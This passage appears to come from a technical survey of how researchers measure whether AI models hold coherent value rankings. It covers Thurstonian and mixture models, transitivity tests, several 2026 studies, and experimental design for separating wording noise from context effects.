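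The *Thurstonian model* treats the utility of each option $i$ as a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Whichever option draws the higher utility wins, so

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi(t),\qquad t=\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. The spread $\sigma_i$ can differ between options, so this model can represent an option that an AI model values very differently from one run to the next.

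In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the Thurstonian model to argue that coherent values emerge as AI models grow. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact. The fitted utilities predicted choices in a separate test set more accurately for larger models. Cycles, in which a model chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin flip.

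Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. One ranking correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

So the choices are far from random, but a single ranking's high accuracy is weaker evidence against several rankings than it seems. Suppose a model follows one ranking on 70% of runs and the exact reverse on the other 30%. On every pair, the option that the first ranking places higher wins 70% of the time. The more common choices therefore contain no cycles, and a single fitted ranking predicts them perfectly, even though 30% of the answers come from the reverse ranking.

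A model with one ranking that answers by coin flip 60% of the time would produce the same percentages, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. More runs of separate pairs can't distinguish this model from one with several rankings. A researcher would have to look at several choices made in the same run, as with the artificial hidden-order model described earlier.

### Three conditions on triples of options

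Some mixtures of rankings do produce detectable patterns in separate choices. Let $p_{xy}$ be the probability that a model chooses $x$ over $y$. Researchers use three conditions to check whether the probabilities for three options are consistent with one another.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if $p_{xy}\ge\tfrac12$ and $p_{yz}\ge\tfrac12$, then $p_{xz}\ge\tfrac12$. The more common choices never form a cycle.
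- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: under the same conditions, $p_{xz}\ge\max(p_{xy},p_{yz})$. The choice between the two most distant options is at least as decisive as either of the others.
- The *triangle condition*: $p_{xy}+p_{yz}-p_{xz}\le 1$, whichever options are called $x$, $y$ and $z$.

Every mixture of rankings satisfies the triangle condition. If 80% of runs rank $x$ over $y$ and 70% rank $y$ over $z$, at least 50% must do both. Those runs also rank $x$ over $z$, so $p_{xz}$ can't be below 50%.

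A mixture can still break weak transitivity. Suppose a model uses each of the orders $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$ on a third of its runs. Two of the three orders put $x$ over $y$, two put $y$ over $z$, and two put $z$ over $x$. Each of these choices therefore has a probability of two-thirds, and together they form a cycle, although every order is coherent. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The triangle condition holds here with equality (⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1), so no mixture of rankings can explain a cycle in which all three choices have probabilities above two-thirds.

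A single ranking can break strong transitivity if some options have noisier utilities than others. Suppose a Thurstonian model gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and spreads of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. It chooses $x$ over $y$ 57% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 99.98% of the time. Strong transitivity requires it to choose $x$ over $z$ at least 99.98% of the time, but it does so only 63% of the time, because the large spread of $x$ makes every choice involving $x$ uncertain.

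| Explanation of the choices | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Thurstonian, equal spreads | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Thurstonian, separate spreads | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| Mixture of rankings | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| One ranking, any error rate up to 50% on each pair | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |

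Choices that violate strong transitivity therefore don't prove that there are several rankings. Violations of weak transitivity are better evidence against a single ranking, and violations of the triangle condition are also evidence against a mixture of rankings.

### Evidence for several rankings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were subjective (which joke is funnier, and which pedestrian to sacrifice to a runaway car) and two had factual answers (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

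Chawla and colleagues put the items in order of their average win rates and measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity:

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\!\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of all triples with $i$ above $j$ and $j$ above $k$. Sampling error alone makes this figure positive, so they simulated 1,000 datasets in which the win probability rose steadily with the gap between two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

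This result also held within each wording and order, so averaging over prompts doesn't explain it. The typical excess over the simulations varied widely. It was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrian dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices if the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that every option's utility varies in the same way. That is reasonable, but they also state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and the Thurstonian example above shows that some don't. The test rejects Bradley–Terry but not the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each option its own spread.

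As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

For each comparison, the AI model picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Then, with probability $\alpha_k$, it chooses between the two options at random with equal chances, and otherwise it follows the scores $\theta_{ik}$ in that ranking. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights $\pi_k$ as an effective number of rankings, $\exp(-\sum_k\pi_k\log\pi_k)$, which equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally.

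They also fitted the mixture to human choices in the pedestrian dilemmas, where several rankings are likely because the data come from many people. They found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of rankings of 2.57. The main one favors sparing children and pregnant women, and the second favors sparing people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the main human one (correlation 0.68).

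Of the 28 combinations of AI model and task, 19 clearly had more than one effective ranking, though four of those 19 estimates failed the study's convergence checks. Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture's predictions by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains on the pedestrian dilemmas and the half-lives.

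### What the extra rankings might be

If switching between rankings caused the violations of strong transitivity, combinations with more rankings should tend to have larger violations. But the two measures often disagree:

| Model and task | Excess shortfall in strong transitivity | Effective rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 1.1 points | 3.12 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, jokes | 1.2 points | 2.00 |
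| Gemma 4 31B, pedestrians | 3.3 points | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, cities | 6.3 points | 4.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 points | 1.00 |

OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest violations on half-lives, yet fitting the mixture yielded only one ranking there. Something other than multiple rankings must be causing violations of strong transitivity in such cases. One possible cause is unequal noise. Another is that the model relies on different features for different pairs, such as age in one comparison and occupation in the next.

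City populations are a useful test because they have right answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. The correct rank is 19th. Triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and don't treat it as a sign of plural values. But a single ranking in which Denver has an unusually large spread would produce similar choices. Uncertainty about one moral case could likewise make a single ranking look like several.

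The number of rankings is doubtful. On jokes and cities, fitting the mixture gave more than one ranking for most models, even though its predictive advantage was small or absent. Two of the estimates, 4.86 and 4.89, are also close to the mixture's maximum of five. When Chawla and colleagues simulated data with known rankings, they recovered the scores almost perfectly for one ranking but less accurately for five, especially for the rankings with little weight. All the simulated data came from mixtures of the kind they were fitting. A more demanding check would simulate one ranking with unequal spreads and count how many rankings the method finds.

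The mixture is also much more flexible than a single Bradley–Terry ranking. With five rankings of 50 items, it has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for the single ranking. Testing on held-out pairs guards against overfitting, but the extra parameters could still be approximating some regular pattern other than separate rankings. Chawla and colleagues didn't include the obvious alternative, a Thurstonian model with a separate spread for each item, which would need only about twice as many parameters as Bradley–Terry. They acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings and that nothing outside the choices themselves has yet confirmed the rankings they found.

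### Exact tests on moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the conditions without fitting any scores. They showed five models pairs of moral violations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's answers, and asked which was worse. Each violation represented one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Six groups of violations, from most to least severe, and two presentation orders gave 12 choice sets per model, or 60 in total. Each set had 21 pairs.

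| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak single order | One ranking predicts the likelier choice on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive single order | The model follows that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | Some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The mixture test has to consider all 5,040 rankings because the triangle condition is sufficient only for five or fewer options. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight decisive sets.

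A pass rate of 36 in 60 for a weak order is far above chance. If a model's choices on the 21 pairs were independent coin flips, they would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. Still, a ranking doesn't necessarily reflect values. If every pair lists its options in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first option will produce a transitive ranking. That ranking reverses when the researcher swaps the order of the options.

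On the fifth group of violations, both Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the weak test under both presentation orders, but swapping the order reversed 20 of the 21 pairs in each model's ranking. On those 20 pairs, the models favoured the option in the same position both times, whatever it was. Changing the presentation order altered the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. Transitivity within one presentation order is poor evidence of a moral ranking unless the ranking also holds when the order is swapped.

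### How averaging creates and destroys order

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 choice sets for each model, the results looked much more orderly. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

Averaging can produce a ranking that neither original set contains. In this example, the choices form a cycle in each set, but the cycles run in opposite directions:

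| | $x$ over $y$ | $y$ over $z$ | $x$ over $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice set 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Choice set 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both sets break the triangle condition, but their average satisfies all three conditions and gives the ranking $xyz$. Averaging can also turn coherent rankings into a cycle, as in the example of the three equally likely orders. The model may therefore never have used the ranking that the average gives, and it may have been coherent every time even if the average is cyclic.

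Wasson and colleagues say that the average rankings match none of the separate ones, but in their own results, GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking on the fourth group of violations under both presentation orders.

The two kinds of averaging also need different justifications. Averaging over presentation orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for one position, and Mazeika and colleagues also used it. Averaging over groups of violations combines choices about different acts, and a model may reasonably rank fairness higher when the unfairness is more serious. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both, so their result doesn't show how much of the new order came from each.

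### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues reject "random utility" in favour of a mixture of rankings, while Wasson and colleagues find that a "general random utility model" usually fails. They conflict partly because they define random utility differently. Chawla and colleagues use the term for fixed scores plus independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Wasson and colleagues let the utilities vary together in any way, which is equivalent to allowing any mixture of rankings.

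Chawla and colleagues' mixture therefore belongs to the class that Wasson and colleagues tested, as do the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models. The mixture's coin flips fit the class because choosing evenly among all possible rankings makes each option in a pair equally likely to rank higher. All of these models are strictly wrong for the 47 choice sets that failed the mixture test.

Rankings may still approximate a model's choices well when those choices fail the mixture test. Suppose a model chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ with probability 0.999, and $x$ over $z$ with probability 0.97. One ranking predicts all three choices almost perfectly, but 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.97 = 1.028, which exceeds the triangle condition's limit of 1. This kind of failure occurred with Llama 4, whose one decisive choice set failed the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed,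 but the distance to the nearest mixture would be more informative.

Chawla and colleagues' held-out test has the opposite limitation. It shows that several rankings usually predict at least as well as one, but a mixture that improves on Bradley–Terry can still fit badly and fail an exact test on the same data.

How the researchers measured the choices also matters. Wasson and colleagues read first-token probabilities with reasoning switched off. These contain no sampling error, so even a tiny deviation counts as a failure. Chawla and colleagues counted sampled answers, in which a deviation of a few points could be chance, and several of their models reasoned before answering. Different lines of reasoning might well produce different rankings. But reasoning can't fully explain the multiple rankings, because Qwen 2.5 14B answers without reasoning and still had more than one effective ranking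 on every task.

Pooling may also account for some of the difference. The mixture was fitted to answers pooled across wordings and orders, while Wasson and colleagues analysed each order separately. Their averages show that pooled choices can fit a mixture even when the separate choices don't.

Finally, the studies had no models or tasks in common. Chawla and colleagues used open models with at most 35 billion parameters, while Wasson and colleagues used mostly larger commercial ones. Neither group ran the other's test on its own data, which would be the simplest way to find out how much the studies really disagree.

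### Making an option better

Changing an option in a way that should have a predictable effect is a stricter test than fitting a ranking to a fixed list of options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and added three worse and three better versions of each, giving seven versions ordered from worst to best. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and GPT-5.5 checked that they were in the right order. Models then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As a statement improves, its win rate against the same alternative should never fall.

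On average, the win rate never fell in 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and a fixed statement, with results ranging from 10.1% for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when models compared two steps directly, they chose the better version 97.3% of the time.

This combination is a problem for mixtures as well as single rankings. If $x^+$ is an improved version of $x$ and $c$ is the fixed alternative, the triangle condition implies

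$$p_{xc}-p_{x^+c}\le 1-p_{x^+x}$$

So if a model chooses the better version of a statement 97.3% of the time, improving the statement can lower its win rate by at most 2.7 points under any mixture of rankings. With 20 choices per comparison, the smallest observable fall is 5 points. Unless it is due to chance, an observed fall therefore means that the model isn't drawing its choices from a fixed set of rankings. However, 97.3% is an average and won't hold for every pair of steps.

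Chance could matter a lot if the 20 choices vary independently. If a win rate truly rises from 35% to 65% in steps of five points, the measured rate would still fall at one or more steps at least two-thirds of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes much of this variation but can turn a tiny change in a close preference into a complete reversal. Most of the falls seem to have been small, since the best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average.

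A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements, because a flat curve never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, but it had the smallest share of comparisons with a detectable upward trend, at 58%. Some of its flat curves may be sensible, since a model may prefer even the worst version of one statement to the alternative. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full model, but also made upward trends less common in each. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore be due to less sensitivity to the improvements. For GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

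Held-out prediction misses most of these problems. Ajayi and colleagues found that the step on the ladder helped predict unseen choices for about 95% of ladders. Even for the GLM-4.5 base model, the step had predictive value on 99% of ladders, though only 10.1% of the comparisons passed the strict test. A general tendency to prefer better versions is enough for good predictions, but coherence requires the model to respect every step.

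The results also complicate the claim that coherence emerges with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B passed about as often as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

### Separating wording from persistent incoherence

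An apparent contradiction can disappear when a researcher rewords the questions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives a formula for separating this instability from contradictions that persist. The paper studies probability judgments, not values, but the method applies to any set of logically related answers.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory won't close, and a model has to judge whether it will. The paper could be careful or careless. If the model gives a 25.8% chance that the paper is careful, an 11.4% chance of closure if so, and a 37.4% chance if not, its overall estimate should be

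$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$$

Potash asked for the overall estimate and its parts in different requests. The residual $r$, which should be zero, is the difference in log-odds between the overall estimate and the one calculated from the parts.

Seven models answered a subset of the questions in three wordings. If $r_{ik}$ is the residual for question $i$ in wording $k$, and $\bar r_i$ is its average over the wordings, the two components are

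$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i\operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik}),\qquad \text{persistent}^2=\frac1n\sum_i\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings. An average of three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so the formula subtracts that third. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero. Without the subtraction, a model with unstable but unbiased answers would look incoherent.

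The correction widens the gap between two models that look alike at first. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, and similar variation between wordings, 0.53 and 0.50. The correction reduced the typical size of their three-wording averages from about 0.33 to 0.11 for GLM and from about 0.40 to 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over more wordings should therefore remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave much of Gemini's. The gap is uncertain, however, because the 95% intervals overlap, at 0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini.

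For most models, the persistent part varied from question to question, so adding a fixed correction to every answer wouldn't remove it. Potash ran each wording only once, so $\hat\sigma^2$ also includes ordinary variation between runs. Running each wording several times would separate this from the variation between wordings.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) applied similar reasoning to preferences expressed in dollars. Six models read a description of a person's tastes and estimated the most that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models also estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If someone would pay at most $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both cost the same, the price of the second room should have to rise by $60 to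 make the two equally attractive.

Ford and colleagues write each answer as

$$Y=m(U^\star)+\delta+\varepsilon$$

where $m(U^\star)$ is the answer implied by the best-fitting set of dollar values, $\varepsilon$ is variation between calls, and $\delta$ is the discrepancy that remains however many calls a researcher averages. They found large persistent discrepancies, especially between the two types of question.

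Switching between several sets of values wouldn't alone explain those discrepancies. If a model values the better room at $50 more on half its runs and $70 more on the rest, its average answer to both types of question should imply a difference of $60. The discrepancy can arise only if the type of question changes which values the model uses or how it turns them into an answer, which is an effect of the instrument, like those Hung found.

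## How to design a study that can tell the two apart

To separate noise from structured context-dependence, a researcher needs to vary contexts, wordings and runs in the same study, then test the conclusion on prompts that weren't used to reach it. Most of the studies described so far don't do all of this. Trhlik and colleagues had only two wordings of each writing task, Hung had one wording per instrument, and Potash ran each wording once.

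### The procedure

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives personal autonomy more weight in news articles than in other settings.

1. *Fix the questions and the contexts.* Choose, say, 30 yes-or-no questions, half of them about autonomy and some of those reversed. Use four contexts: the bare question, a news article, a school essay and a video script.
2. *Write several wordings inside each context.* Write ten question templates and use all ten in every context. Vary the phrasing of the instructions that set the context too.
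3. *Counterbalance the option order.* Put "yes" first in half the calls for each prompt and "no" first in the rest, and record the order.
4. *Repeat each prompt.* Collect at least two runs in each order, with new reasoning each time.
5. *State the predicted direction of each shift.* Here, news articles should bring more yeses on the autonomy questions, fewer on the reversed ones and no change on the others.
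6. *Hold out some wordings and questions.* Set aside three templates and ten questions for the final test.

With two runs in each order, this design takes 4,800 calls.

The first step is difficult because a new context can also change the test itself. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into smaller ones and combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, but it had also dropped the answer options from most of the smaller tasks. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed most of the scores by about 5–20 points. Scoring errors can also distort the comparison. A script that read the word "I" as an answer letter produced a 48-point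 gap between two scaffolds, which fell to 15 points once Gringras fixed the script. Reading some raw prompts and replies from every context is an easy way to catch such problems.

One bad wording can also greatly inflate the estimated effect of wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%.

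Predicting the direction of change in advance makes the test more sensitive, because random changes go both ways and cancel out. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.9% of the answers changed. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the count of changed answers gave no evidence that gender mattered more than paraphrasing. They therefore also recommend coding opposite edits as +1 and −1 and testing whether the answers move in the predicted direction. Their framework detected a small but clear gender bias on a task that involved guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

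Written predictions also leave a record of which ones failed. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), a study of ways to shorten the text a model reads, recorded 51 predictions, each before the first model request of the analysis it covered. Of these, 36 held, 4 partly held, 7 failed and 4 remained unresolved.

A prediction of no change needs a margin within which changes count as negligible, since failing to find a shift may only mean the study was too small. Gringras set the margin at two points in advance and counted an effect as negligible if its whole 90% confidence interval fell within that margin. One scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points. This effect was statistically significant but negligible by that standard.

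### How many wordings and how many runs

With 20 calls to spend on one question in one context, a researcher could run two wordings ten times each or twenty wordings once. The variance of the context's average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between runs of one wording, $V$ is the number of wordings and $N$ is the total number of calls. Suppose the wording variance is 0.04 and the run variance is 0.16.

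| Wordings | Runs of each | Variance from wordings | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.10 |

Run-to-run noise contributes the same amount in every row because its contribution depends only on the total number of calls. Even unlimited runs of two wordings would leave a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the standard error from running twenty wordings once each.

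The advantage shrinks when the researcher estimates the difference between two contexts using the same templates in both, because only wording effects that differ between the contexts affect that estimate.

Running each of twenty wordings once gives the most precise average, but no design with one run per prompt can separate the effect of wording from randomness. Running ten wordings twice each raises the standard error only from 0.10 to 0.11 and lets the researcher estimate the two variances separately.

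Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about coding tests in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Repetition was more useful for estimating the variance components, which took only two or three runs. The 14% figure may not carry over to answers about values, because the temperature was only 0.3 and a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

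Wordings also cost more than calls, because somebody has to write them and check that they keep the meaning. Adapted to wordings, the formula that Zhou and colleagues give for the best number of runs is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2\,c_w}{\sigma_w^2\,c_r}}$$

where $c_w$ is the cost of a wording and $c_r$ the cost of a run. With the variances above, the answer is two runs if a wording costs as much as a run, and ten if it costs 25 times as much.

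### Error that more data doesn't remove

A researcher who ignores the variance between wordings becomes more confident as the data grow, without becoming more accurate. Suppose the researcher in the example uses two wordings and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the run variance alone. With ten runs of each wording, the interval contains the true average about 71% of the time. With a hundred runs of each, this falls to 30%, because the interval has narrowed around the average of those two wordings.

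Messing showed the same effect with real data. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had three other models judge 4,676 of these matches under five wordings of the instructions, and took the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the target. A standard 95% interval from one judge and one wording performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time. With $V$ wordings and $J$ judges, the variance of the average can't fall below roughly

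$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_J^2$ are the variances due to wordings and judges. The number of matches doesn't appear in this expression. Intervals that included these sources contained the target at least 95% of the time. They were somewhat too wide for it, since they also allowed for judges and wordings outside the study.

On a safety benchmark with 141 responses, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. Repeated runs and the main effect of wording each accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with one wording and one judge, using three of each without repeats cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In Messing's safety and ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller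 than the corrected ones.

The result about judges matters for studies of values that use a model to classify open-ended answers. Wording had a small effect on this benchmark but may have a larger one elsewhere, so Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the largest source of error before spending the main budget.

### Predicting answers to new wordings and new questions

Held-out prediction is the central test because it asks directly whether a pattern recurs. The researcher fits three statistical models to the log-odds of a yes:

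- *No context*: $\alpha_q$, a separate level for each question.
- *General shift*: $\alpha_q+\beta_c$, in which a context moves every question by the same amount.
- *Question by context*: $\alpha_q+\beta_c+(\alpha\beta)_{qc}$, in which a context can move each question differently.

Each one then predicts the probability of a yes for prompts that use the held-out templates. A simple score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If the true probability is $p$ and the prediction is $\hat p$, the expected error is $p(1-p)+(p-\hat p)^2$. The first term is the variance between runs, which no prediction can remove.

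The artificial models from earlier show what results to expect with plenty of data. In the last row, the researcher has accidentally used only wordings that favour "yes" in one context and only wordings that favour "no" in the other.

| Artificial model | No context | General shift | Question by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: 50% yes everywhere | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Context: 90% yes in A, 10% in B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
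| Reversing: A and B have opposite effects on two halves of the questions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Wording: 90% or 10% yes, depending on the wording | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Testing on a balanced set of new wordings exposes the accident in the last row. The general-shift model's error rises from 0.09 to 0.41, which is higher than the error from ignoring the context. New runs of the old prompts wouldn't expose this problem.

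The test also penalises fitting noise. Suppose the coin model answers each question ten times in each of four contexts. Predicting from the raw shares of yeses gives an expected error of 0.275 if each question has a separate share for each context, compared with 0.256 if each question has one share pooled across contexts.

Predicting answers to new questions is a harder test. The question-by-context model has no term for a question outside the data it was fitted to, so the researcher needs a rule that predicts the shift in answers from a feature of the question. For example, people could rate how much each question concerns autonomy before anyone sees the answers. The researcher also needs the new question's answers in the bare context as a baseline for the predicted shift.

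Suppose news articles raised the log-odds of a yes by 1 on the autonomy questions used for fitting and left the others unchanged. Two new questions, one about autonomy and one not, each get 60% yes when asked without context. For the same questions in a news article, the rule predicts 80% for the autonomy question and 60% for the other. A general shift of 0.5 predicts 71% for both, and the no-context model predicts 60% for both. If the rule is right, the expected squared errors are 0.20 for the rule, 0.21 for the general shift and 0.22 for no context. The differences look small because 0.20 of each error is variance between runs, which no model can remove. The general shift removes about half of the avoidable error, and the rule removes all of it.

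*From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), a study of how children learn language, offers a template for this test. It uses 13,169 judgments by children about verbs in five languages, with sixty verbs in each. It holds out all the judgments about a verb together and predicts them from the verb's meaning and how often it occurs in various constructions, using coefficients fitted only to the other verbs. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling verbs, not single judgments.

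A study of values should likewise hold out whole questions, including every paraphrase. If a researcher splits the answers at random, the same prompt will appear on both sides of the split and the wording model will pass the test. If the shifts recur under new wordings but the rule fails on new questions, the answers depend on context, though the researcher hasn't found a common consideration behind them.

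### What chance alone would produce

Like the exchange-rate ratios described earlier, the gap between the highest and lowest averages can be large even when context has no effect. With five contexts, and independent errors with a standard error of 0.10 (10 points) for each average, chance alone produces a gap of about 23 points in a typical study and more than 39 points in one study in twenty.

Any measure, however complicated, can be compared with its values on simulated data in which context has no effect. The researcher fits a model without context effects, keeping the estimated variance between wordings and runs and the real pattern of missing answers. The researcher then generates perhaps a thousand datasets from that model and runs the whole analysis on each. A real result is notable only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated ones. In Hung's simulations, an instrument share that should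 have been zero averaged 27.8%, which shows why comparing a result with zero is not enough. But the simulation is only as good as the fitted model. If the model leaves out the variance between wordings, ordinary wording effects will look like context effects.

A *permutation test* creates the comparison from the real answers instead. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a version for open-ended text. They collect equal numbers of replies to two prompts and measure how similar the replies are within the first prompt and between the two. They then shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is

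$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}$$

For yes-or-no answers, the difference in the share of yeses can replace the similarity measure.

The method assumes that the replies are *exchangeable*, meaning that any shuffle would be equally likely if the change of prompt had no effect. Replies to different wordings aren't exchangeable. With two separate wordings in each context, ten runs of each wording and the variances used above, shuffling individual replies would give a false positive about a quarter of the time instead of 5%.

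If both contexts use the same templates, the solution is to swap the context labels within each template, moving all of its runs together. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, uses 10,000 swaps of this kind within matched pairs. Five templates allow only 32 arrangements of the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six templates, and a test of a predicted direction needs at least five.

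The procedure above has 30 questions and six pairs of contexts, which makes 180 tests. About nine would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00028. Ten templates allow 1,024 arrangements, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.00098. That is above the corrected threshold, so no question could pass, however large its shift.

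It is better to test a few predictions, such as whether each of the three writing tasks leads to more yes answers on the autonomy questions as a group. Gringras used *Holm's method*, which is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection against false positives. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

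The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is usually more suitable for making an exploratory list of questions whose answers shift. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, rather than the chance of making even one. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) used it to test whether changes to a prompt affected a model's use of 78 vocabulary items. A researcher could use the procedure to choose questions for a follow-up study, then test those questions with new wordings.

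### How little a handful of models can settle

A study that is well designed for one AI model may still provide little evidence about AI models in general. Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers, but the generalizability analysis included only five models because the sixth had no usable data on one benchmark. The analysis tested whether differences between the models' average safety scores would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with either a useless score or a very reliable one.

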